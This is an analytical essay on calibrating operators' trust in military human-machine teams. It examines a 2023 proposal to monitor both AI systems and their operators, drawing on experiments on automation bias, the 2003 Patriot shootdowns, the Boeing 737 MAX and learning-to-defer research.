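# Monitoring Both the Machine and Its Operators to Calibrate Trust in Military Human-Machine Teams

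## The proposal and its terms

Human-machine teaming is the military term for one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, each able to affect the result. Examples include a pilot flying alongside an uncrewed aircraft and an intelligence analyst searching drone footage with software that marks vehicles. The operator is the person who uses the system, supervises it or acts on its output. Armed forces want such teams because machines can take over dangerous work and process some information faster than people can, while people supply judgement about context. But the operator must keep deciding whether to go along with the machine. An operator who relies on it more or less than it deserves loses part of the benefit, and in a weapon system the consequences can be much worse.

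Most defence research on the problem has concentrated on the machine. In *Trusted Partners*, a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI that studied trust in human-machine teams directly. Most of the work aimed to make systems more reliable, more transparent or better at explaining their output.

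Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommended that armed forces consider monitoring the people who work with an AI system as well as the system itself. The essay appeared that March in the online national security magazine *War on the Rocks*. All three were then fellows at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The proposal reflects the military flying background of two of them. John Christianson was a US Air Force colonel and F-15E weapons systems officer who had also served as a safety officer, and Courtney Stiles Herdt was a US Navy commander and helicopter pilot. Di Cooke was a researcher who had worked on AI policy with the British Ministry of Defence.

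In a short passage, Christianson and colleagues first suggest monitoring operators as one possible precaution. They point to the cameras that watch drivers in partly automated cars, but concede that video may not suit every military application. By the end of the essay they are firmer, arguing that operators "need to be monitored as well" because operators in automated-vehicle accidents failed to watch the system properly. They do not say exactly what to measure, who should see the results, or what should happen to an operator whose behaviour looks wrong.

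Besides monitoring, Christianson and colleagues recommend training on the limits of the AI system and on how people come to trust technology, so that operators can notice their own bad habits. They also want armed forces to introduce AI in phases, through exercises and limited uses, before certifying it fully. As a warning they cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed everyone on board, though they acknowledge that the software was not true AI. They argue that Boeing trusted the software too much and that the regulator trusted Boeing too much. The example is a good argument for slow introduction and hard testing, but it does little to support monitoring operators, since the misplaced trust they describe was that of the manufacturer and the regulator, not the pilots. Their example of a phased approach done well is the Air Force's 350th Spectrum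 Warfare Wing, where Christianson was about to become vice commander. The wing planned to use machine learning first to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software.

### The aviation model

Christianson and colleagues cite a 2021 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, for the idea of monitoring both the machine and its operators. The article begins with a successful test in which an uncrewed MQ-25 tanker refuelled a Navy fighter in the air, and its question is how aircrew could come to trust an autonomous wingman in combat.

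According to the *Proceedings* article, naval aviation already has a method for calibrating trust. Aircrew's trust in each other and in their aircraft depends on what the article calls "continuously assessed diagnostics". Students complete hundreds of hours of classes, simulators and flights, with a documented standard at each stage, before they earn the gold wings of a naval aviator. Aircraft undergo built-in tests and checks before every flight, with a signature from the plane captain, the sailor responsible for the aircraft's condition on deck. The article proposes a similar process for an autonomous wingman, which would be certified for a particular mission, have its software and hardware checked before flight, and clearly report problems to the human pilot. The article also recommends new specialists, some of whom would track changes in the algorithm's performance and overrule it when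 its decisions fall outside set limits.

People in the service have long used this analogy. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a fighter tactics instructor interviewed in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, described an aviator's wings as a sign of trust earned in an established training pipeline, and asked how to carry that over to drones. He wanted to be able to debrief a machine as he would a colleague, asking why it did one thing and not another.

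Christianson and colleagues describe the *Proceedings* article as a framing of "dual monitoring", which credits it with more than it proposes. The article does describe the continuous assessment of both aircraft and aviators, but the new monitoring it recommends is aimed at the AI. It addresses the risk that aviators will trust the wingman too little to use it, and does not propose watching them for signs that they trust it too much. The evaluations it describes establish whether a person can fly to standard, and a pilot could pass all of them and still accept whatever an autonomous wingman reports. The 2023 essay therefore makes an important addition to the model by using a practice for establishing competence to also find out whether people rely on a machine properly.

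Joint monitoring here means the ongoing measurement of both the machine's performance and the operator's behaviour or state, with the two records read together. Aviation offers a precedent for keeping both records. Reading them together goes further, because aviation organisations normally use test results to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly and separate evaluations to judge whether an aviator is.

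### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an attitude, the quality that justifies that attitude, or the behavior that follows from it. The argument for joint monitoring depends on distinguishing these three meanings.

Trust is the operator's expectation of how well the machine will do the task, an attitude that nobody can observe directly. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually does the task under given conditions. In *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for people who test US military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) stress that trustworthiness changes with the operating environment and the goals of the person relying on the machine. Reliance is the observable act of using or following the machine.

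Suppose an analyst's software marks vehicles correctly in nine out of ten frames of drone footage when the air is clear, and in six out of ten when there is haze. Those rates are the software's trustworthiness. The analyst's trust is the rate she expects, nine out of ten, and her reliance is accepting the marks without looking at the frames. Her expectation is right in clear air, but she keeps it when haze comes in, and then she trusts the software too much. A colleague knows the software is poor in haze, but he also accepts every mark because he has four hundred frames to clear before a convoy leaves. In haze he trusts the software less than she does but relies on it just as much, so a supervisor who had only the log of accepted marks could not tell the two analysts apart.

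The second analyst is a realistic case, since trust influences how much people rely on a system but does not determine it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not highly trust. According to Razin and Alexander, this can happen when a machine explains so much that operators, overloaded with information, fall back on its output. Conversely, an analyst may think highly of the software but still check every frame because a standing order requires it.

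Calibrated trust matches the machine's trustworthiness and changes with it. An analyst who expects any software to score nine out of ten will be right about a program that does, but only by luck. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Establishing this requires observation both in conditions where the machine does well and in conditions where it does badly, not just a single correct reading.

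Over-trust is expecting more of the machine than it can deliver, and under-trust is expecting less. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, turned these definitions into something that an observer could check. Let A be the probability that the machine does a task correctly and T the operator's estimate of A. Let M be the probability that the operator, working by hand, does the task correctly, and S the operator's own estimate of M, in other words self-confidence. In the plain sense, over-trust is T > A. Since T is hard to measure, Okamura and Yamada substituted a pair of conditions:

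- Over-trust: T > S and M > A. The operator thinks the machine is the better of the two, and in fact it is the worse.
- Under-trust: T < S and M < A. The operator thinks the machine is the worse of the two, and in fact it is the better.

An observer can then infer the first half of each condition from the operator's behavior. An operator who hands the task to the machine presumably believes that T > S, and one who does it by hand presumably believes the opposite. The observer still needs estimates of M and A.

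The plain sense and the substitute sometimes disagree. If a machine is right 70 per cent of the time and an operator thinks it is right 80 per cent of the time, he over-trusts it in the plain sense. But if he knows that he would be right only 60 per cent of the time alone, he does not over-trust it by Okamura and Yamada's conditions, and handing over the task is the correct choice. Their conditions identify the errors that damage the work, which are probably the ones a commander cares about. They also assume that the operator chose freely. The analyst with four hundred frames and a deadline hands over the task while believing that he would do it better himself, so his choice does not show that he trusts the machine more than himself.

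Three other terms recur in the argument. Automation bias is the tendency to favour information from an automated system over other information. Behavioural adaptation, an idea Christianson and colleagues borrow from road safety research, is when people take more risk because a safety measure or a capable machine makes them feel safer. A trust cue is a signal meant to make an operator reconsider how far they rely on the machine, such as the red warning triangle that Okamura and Yamada showed some participants in a drone simulation.

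In their 2023 essay, Christianson and colleagues write of calibrating trust and building trust as if these were a single aim. They expect monitoring to build trust in the team and early exposure to AI in training to solidify it. The two aims coincide only where operators trust the machine too little. Where they trust it too much, calibration means lowering trust, and a programme designed to build it would make matters worse. Razin and Alexander warn test officials against this, adding that vendors have an interest in maximising trust. Calibration is the better reading of what Christianson and colleagues want, because the essay's title and most of its examples concern people who trusted a machine too much.

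### Whose trust, and in what

"Trust in the team" can refer to at least four relations, and a measure that improves one may harm another or leave it unchanged.

Most research examines the relation defined above, the operator's trust in the machine, and joint monitoring is supposed to correct it.

A commander's trust is different because it concerns what a pilot and an autonomous wingman will achieve together. The machine's test scores and the pilot's qualifications are relevant, but neither shows how often the pilot will overrule the machine when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Commanders may also want other kinds of evidence. Razin and Alexander quote Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2021 that operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems, whereas commanders must come to trust the systems' legal, ethical and moral foundations. Balis and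 O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command for the Royal United Services Institute in London, add political leaders and the public to those whose trust is needed.

The machine's estimate of the operator is computed from behaviour or physiological signals, and it can be wrong, like any other output of the machine. Calling it trust stretches the word. Balis and O'Neill described trust at the current level of AI as running one way, from human to machine, because AI did not yet assess human performance. This was already a slight oversimplification in 2022, since Okamura and Yamada's software had assessed users' reliance from their choices two years earlier. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US Air Force Academy, describe a line of work on what they call "machine-readable humans", in which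 a system measures the person and adapts its feedback accordingly. Their own aim is a team in which human and machine continuously adjust to each other. Automated joint monitoring would depend heavily on the machine's estimate of the operator, but monitoring by a squadron's instructors might not use it at all.

The last relation is the operator's trust in those who monitor. The *Proceedings* article touches on this under the heading of ethics, asking whether the Navy will store what an aviator says to an autonomous system to train the next version, and whether contractors or foreign partners will have access to it as well as government officials. Aviation has rules on the use of recorded flight data for much the same reason. Operators may trust the machine but suspect that the record will be used to discipline them, and may then act to look good in it. Christianson and colleagues do not discuss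 this possibility. When they predict that monitoring will build trust in the human-machine team, they seem to have in mind the operator and the commander, not the operator and the people reading the data.

### The argument in four premises

The 2023 essay is a piece of advocacy, and it moves quickly from the observation that drivers paid too little attention to automated cars to the recommendation that armed forces monitor operators. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

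1. Operators' trust often departs from what the machine can do, and operators do not correct it unaided.
2. Measuring the machine alone can neither reveal this nor correct it.
3. Someone can measure operator behaviour well enough, and soon enough, to act on it.
4. Acting on both measurements improves reliance by more than the monitoring costs.

Christianson and colleagues argue for the first half of premise 1 at length, with examples from websites, smart devices and cars. The second half needs separate support, since occasional errors that people soon correct would hardly justify a system of surveillance. Okamura and Yamada supply a reason. People revise their trust only when they meet new evidence, and they often meet it only after they change what they do. An operator who always lets the machine inspect the road never finds out what a manual inspection would have caught, and one who has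 stopped using the machine never finds out that it has improved. Both continue as before until something external interrupts the habit. The word "unaided" also matters, because Christianson and colleagues believe that people can correct themselves once they realise what they are doing, and recommend training for that reason. Since training is an aid, premise 1 could be true and monitoring still unnecessary if training were enough by itself.

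Premise 2 is a reply to anyone who would spend the money on a better machine instead. Konaev and colleagues judged technical improvements "necessary, but not sufficient" for calibrating trust, and Razin and Alexander insist that testers cannot evaluate an AI system in operational tests without its operators. The premise claims that a record of the machine's errors does not contain the operator's response to them, which is fairly clear. It also claims that better information about the machine could never correct the operator, which is less clear, because a display of the machine's current reliability might do so without anyone watching the operator.

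The essay does not argue for premise 3. Christianson and colleagues assume that there is something to measure and that the measurement will be good enough, perhaps because aviation already evaluates its people so thoroughly. But those evaluations concern skill, which an instructor can see. Trust is hidden, and visible reliance is an uncertain guide to it. What counts as "soon enough" also depends on the task, since an analyst's supervisor may have hours to notice a bad pattern, while the supervisor of a missile-defence crew may have seconds.

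Premise 4 compares the benefit of monitoring with its drawbacks, and both need numbers or at least estimates. The benefit is the errors that monitoring prevents. The drawbacks are the money and staff it takes, the false alarms, the distraction, and whatever people do differently because someone is watching them. Christianson and colleagues assert the benefit but, apart from remarking that video will not suit every setting, do not discuss the drawbacks. Joint monitoring must also be compared with training, phased introduction and a better machine, and has to achieve something that these would not have achieved with fewer drawbacks.

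If all four premises hold for a given team and task, the armed force should monitor the operators as well as the AI, read the two records together, and intervene when an operator's reliance no longer fits what the machine can do. The intervention might be a trust cue on a screen, a return to training, a change in the machine, or removing the machine from that task.

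## How operators come to trust a machine too much or too little

Operators can end up with the wrong level of trust without being careless. Suppose the analyst who reviews drone footage in clear air needs a minute to check one of the software's marks, and a missed error leads to an hour of rework. Checking is then worthwhile as long as she thinks the software is wrong more than once in sixty marks. If she starts with no opinion and updates by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a short record, she puts the chance of an error at 1/(n + 2) after n correct marks in a row. Her estimate falls to one in sixty after 58 correct marks, and from then on she can reasonably stop checking.

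When haze comes in, she misses the errors because she is no longer looking at the frames, and every mark she accepts unchecked feels like another success. Okamura and Yamada described this loop. It can also lead to too little trust. By the same rule, a colleague who finds errors in the first two marks he checks will put the chance of an error at three in four. If he goes back to marking by hand, he will never learn whether those two errors were bad luck.

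Experiments suggest that long runs of correct output make people worse at catching mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation they used was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People using the consistent automation may still do better overall, because it makes fewer errors.

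Attention also drifts because supervising a reliable machine is mostly waiting. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls a US Army general asking how to keep air defence crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators with other work to do will turn to it, much as drivers look away from the road when the car steers itself. This can lead to errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator acts on wrong advice from the machine. The experiments below measure only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about boredom, but they do test two other suspected causes, time pressure and output that looks authoritative.

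### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026), examined how readily people accept confident, well-phrased errors. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. Participants solved seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Some participants had an on-screen chatbot they could consult or ignore. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but the model's age matters little because hidden instructions fixed its answers. The chatbot gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation either way.

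In the first experiment, run in a university laboratory, 238 of the 359 participants had the chatbot. They consulted it on a little over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. People with it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 against 65 for those working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

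The 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, so a participant who would have made the same mistake unaided still counts as having followed the machine. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, and is still large.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds for each problem. Those with the limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time, no more often than those without it (74.6 per cent). But on a problem that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent under the limit, partly because Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as wrong. Across all three experiments, people under time pressure who had consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one only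 6.2 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than usual. More of them rejected its answer and then gave a different wrong one. Hurried operators may be as willing as ever to overrule the machine but less able to find the right answer themselves.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, used a task closer to military work. Some 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their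 answer. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested or as still undergoing tests. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time, somewhat more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. With other factors held constant, the probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle of the range and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

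The curve is clear, but it does not establish that last step. The advice was right only by chance, so how often people changed their answers cannot show whether they changed them at the right moments. The most knowledgeable participants changed their answers less often than the beginners whom the theory describes as averse to AI. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

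In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see from the picture whether the AI was wrong, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the analysis counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for personal differences, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

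This is good evidence that over-trust varies between groups, but it has some weaknesses. The cadets volunteered, they took the test three years after the public did, and their result rests on 20 errors. They were also much better at the task, averaging 77 per cent during practice against the public's 52 per cent, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference in over-trust.

The cadets also responded strongly to how the survey described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing tests. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the cadets were relying on an official assurance. Kahn and colleagues see their response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be in an army whose certificates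 were reliable. But the cadets would also have put more trust in a certified system with an undiscovered fault.

### Leaving a better machine unused

Under-trust attracts less notice, because an operator who ignores good advice often just works more slowly or misses something that nobody else saw. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of the easier rounds. These figures are doubtful evidence that under-trust is far more common than over-trust, because the public's count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The public's rate comes from 1,592 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in 45 per cent). Someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would then appear to have rejected correct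 advice.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment contains a clearer case of too little trust, although they do not present it as one. Under the 30-second limit, people working unaided solved about a third of the problems, while the chatbot was right about half the time, so it was more accurate than a typical participant. Participants who consulted it no more than once got 34.0 per cent right. Those who used it more got 71.3 per cent right when it was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong, an average of about 42 per cent, which is about eight points higher. With unlimited time, the two groups did almost equally well, at around 50 per cent.

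In Okamura and Yamada's terms, the deadline lowered the person's own chance of success (M) below the machine's (A), but many people did not change their behavior. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Nobody told them how accurate the chatbot was, so ignoring it was a reasonable choice. Operators who are given a new system without seeing its test results are in the same position.

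People can also trust a good machine too little. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it err. Self-confidence has a similar effect, and stress can make the problem worse. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A single event cannot show how common such errors are, but it is a serious objection to any programme that treats lower trust as safer.

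### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system that classifies objects on radar. In automatic mode, it fires at those it classifies as threats unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the main phase of the war, these two and nine against ballistic missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, took part in the laboratory's review of the shootings. He had argued against using automatic mode since 1992 and so had a position to defend, but a British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training.

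The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a series of failures:

- Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.
- The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Patriot sent an electronic identification request, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.
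- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of request that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.
- They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Had they waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to a US military news report, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board included those procedures among the causes. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms.

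After this the Army left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before firing. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley writes that the officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed the first available launcher to fire, and it destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The officer had either forgotten the mode or never known it, which is a different error from trusting the machine too much, but over-trust also played a part. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The second look probably gave little protection because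 everyone saw the same misleading data.

In Hawley's account, Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army complacent about the system's automatic mode, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that crew training never covered this.

Missile warnings in 2003 were also less reliable than they seemed, because coalition aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. SpaceNews, reporting on a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, gives about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in thirty days. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles and nine real ones. A crew could have watched it classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still have had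 good reason to doubt its next missile warning. The board, as quoted in MIT Technology Review, thought that so much automation would suit a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face.

These crews trusted Patriot too much and had little chance of finding out. A supervisor who compared their behaviour with doctrine would have seen nothing wrong, because they were doing exactly what the Army had taught them. To detect the problem, the supervisor would have had to compare their behaviour with Patriot's known faults.

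### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which Christianson and colleagues cite as a warning, is a difficult case for operator monitoring. In the crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew in the first crash could hardly have trusted it too much. Both crews resisted it, as well-calibrated operators should when a machine is wrong. A monitor would have recorded that resistance but done nothing about the misplaced trust of Boeing and the regulator.

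Records of what pilots did might still have helped prevent the first crash. The evening before, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. If someone had reviewed that crew's actions together with the flight data overnight, the airline might have grounded the aircraft. This supports using operators' behaviour as evidence about the machine, but not the claim that operators misjudge the machine and need correcting.

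### Whether training and experience are enough

The second half of premise 1 would be false if people soon learned how far to trust a machine. Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that they can learn this to some extent. Half of its 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Participants had only seven problems in which to learn, and because the same group received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

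Few operators receive feedback like this. An analyst may wait weeks to hear whether a vehicle was really a missile launcher, if she hears at all. Patriot crews could practise against real missiles only in wartime. Without feedback, experience can make over-trust worse, as it seems to have done in the years after 1991.

The evidence on training is mixed. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and responsible use, which may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove it. Patriot crews were fully trained too, but largely through what an Army inquiry called "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley warns against blaming the operators for this, and quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such practice would at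 least show crews how the machine fails, which they do not learn from years of smooth operation.

Premise 1 therefore holds best for operators who seldom learn whether the machine was right or who were trained to trust it. It holds less well for people who get prompt feedback or have practised with a machine that makes mistakes, though even they do not correct themselves completely. Its claim that trust "often" goes wrong remains unproven for serving personnel, because the experiments tested students, cadets and members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, and the Patriot cases show only that trained crews can make the same mistake.

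## Why measuring the machine alone is not enough

According to Premise 2, an armed force cannot detect or correct its operators' misplaced trust by working on the machine alone. Such work could include testing the system in more conditions, showing its current reliability on a screen, and sounding an alarm when that reliability drops.

Measuring the machine alone is not enough to apply Okamura and Yamada's conditions, which compare the machine's success rate (A), the operator's success rate (M), the operator's estimate of the machine's rate (T) and the operator's estimate of their own rate (S). Perfect test data on the machine would supply only A. The plain definition of over-trust, T > A, does not require M, but it still requires T, which no test of the machine can supply.

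The second half of the premise, that better information about the machine cannot correct the operator, is harder to establish.

### An alarm that makes the result worse

Suppose a drone inspects roads for potholes. It is right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in bad, the rates Okamura and Yamada set in their simulator. Its operator is right 75 per cent of the time in any weather. He has 50 inspections to do in each kind of weather, and can leave each one to the drone or do it himself.

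If he always relies on the drone, he can expect 45 correct results in good weather and 25 in bad, 70 in all. If he never relies on it, he can expect 75. If he uses the drone in good weather and takes over in bad, he can expect 45 plus 37.5, or 82.5. An alarm that sounded whenever the drone's success rate dropped would tell him when to switch, so nobody would need to watch him.

Now suppose he is tired and right only 45 per cent of the time. Always relying on the drone still gives 70 per cent accuracy. If he obeys the alarm and takes over in bad weather, accuracy is 67.5 per cent, with 45 points from the drone in good weather and 22.5 from him in bad weather.

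| Operator's own success rate | Always relies | Never relies | Takes over in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 70 | 75 | 82.5 |
| 45 per cent | 70 | 45 | 67.5 |

The alarm measured the drone correctly both times, but it misled the tired operator because its designer had assumed that a person would always do better than a drone that is right half the time.

The harm in this example is small, however. Having the operator take over the 50 bad-weather inspections adds 12.5 correct results if he is rested and loses 2.5 if he is tired. If he is tired a fifth of the time, the alarm still adds 9.5 correct results on average, and an alarm that also allowed for his tiredness would add 10. That difference of half a correct result per 50 inspections would not justify much monitoring. The simple alarm would do more harm than good only if he were tired more than five-sixths of the time.

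The result changes if the drone handles bad weather better and is right 70 per cent of the time. Taking over then gains only 2.5 results when the operator is rested and loses 12.5 when he is tired. If he is tired a fifth of the time, obeying the alarm loses half a result on average, so a sensible designer would leave the alarm out. An alarm that allowed for his tiredness would gain an average of 2. Information about the operator is therefore most useful when his success rate is sometimes above the machine's and sometimes below it. If one of them is always better, the information does not change who should do the task.

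### Operators who tire

Some professionals do vary this much. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Specificity reflects only false alarms, so the figures don't show whether the radiologists also missed more cancers.

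Mou and colleagues work on "learning to defer", in which software decides whether to answer each case itself or hand it to a human expert. Most earlier versions assumed that the expert's ability stays the same. In theirs, the software should hand a case to the expert if the expert's chance of getting it right at that moment is at least as high as the probability the software gives its own best answer. When the software should hand over therefore changes as the person tires, even if the machine stays the same.

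Handovers can also cause the tiredness. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy depends on accumulated workload, which grows with each case passed to them. In one illustrative curve, accuracy starts at 80 per cent, rises to 95 as the expert warms up, and then falls towards 50. The model leaves out recovery during a session, so it may exaggerate the decline. But it suggests that an alarm that kept triggering handovers to the drone operator through a long storm could leave the rested man in the first example as tired as the other.

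Neither model shows that anyone has to watch operators minute by minute. Mou and colleagues tested their software on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real people labelling pictures. Software that allowed for changes in the expert's accuracy beat a version that ignored them by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. When they withheld all information about whether the expert had been right so far, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because the position in the session already predicted most of the expert's decline. Live feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it added only about 0.6 points even in a test where the expert's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points.

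These simulations use a simple task, and a crew on night watch may be less predictable than someone labelling pictures. But an armed force that has measured how its operators' performance declines over a shift might get most of the benefit of monitoring them just by tracking how long they have been on duty. Premise 2 requires information about the operator, but that information can sometimes come from an earlier test.

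### Comparing both sides case by case

Weather is only a rough guide to the machine's reliability. Software that does badly in fog on average may still give a nearly certain answer for one clear frame. Many AI systems therefore attach a confidence figure to each answer, and a common rule is to follow the answer if the figure is above a fixed threshold, such as 70 per cent.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, proposed comparing the AI's and the person's chances of being right on each case, which they call "correctness likelihood". A rule that accepts the AI's answer only when its confidence is above 70 per cent in effect assumes that the person is right 70 per cent of the time on every case. The rule would reject the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is 60 per cent and the person's chance of being right is 50, and accept it when the figures are 80 and 95. In both cases,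 it chooses the answer less likely to be right.

A person's chance of being right is hard to estimate. Asking them does not seem to work, since Ma and colleagues found in a small study that people's stated confidence had no statistical relation to their accuracy. They instead built a simple set of rules that imitated 20 of each person's earlier decisions, then checked how well the rules did on ten similar cases with known answers. In a trial, 30 people predicted incomes with an AI. Among the cases that only the person or only the AI got right, comparing their estimated chances of being right favoured the correct one 76.4 per cent of the time, against 66.7 per cent for the fixed threshold.

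That is a modest improvement, and even a perfect estimate would leave some errors, because an answer given with an accurate confidence of 80 per cent is still wrong one time in five. The method may also be hard to transfer to military work, because Ma and colleagues doubt that written rules can imitate how people judge images. Like the fatigue models, it uses a record of what the person did earlier, and they did not update it while people worked with the AI.

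### Relying on a machine without trusting it

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an observer can tell what operators believe from what they do, which is true only if operators choose freely.

Participants were not entirely free to choose between automatic and manual inspection even in Okamura and Yamada's simulator. The researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15 and the flight to the next site another 10. Inspecting all 22 sites by hand would therefore have taken 550 seconds, but participants had only 510, so even someone who distrusted the drone had a reason to let it inspect automatically. Okamura and Yamada reply that participants did more inspections by hand after a warning, despite the extra time, so the time limit cannot have been the main reason for their choices. This is a fair point about the choices overall, but it does not show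 whether any particular choice reflected trust or time pressure.

They suggest correcting for such pressures by multiplying M by a factor, γ, which is below 1 when a person has reasons to avoid doing the task by hand. If γ is 0.6, a manual success rate of 75 per cent counts as 45 per cent. That is below the drone's 50 per cent in bad weather, so the software would no longer label a busy operator's use of the drone as over-trust. This would spare him a pointless warning, but it would not make the inspections more accurate, and someone would have to estimate γ again whenever his other duties changed.

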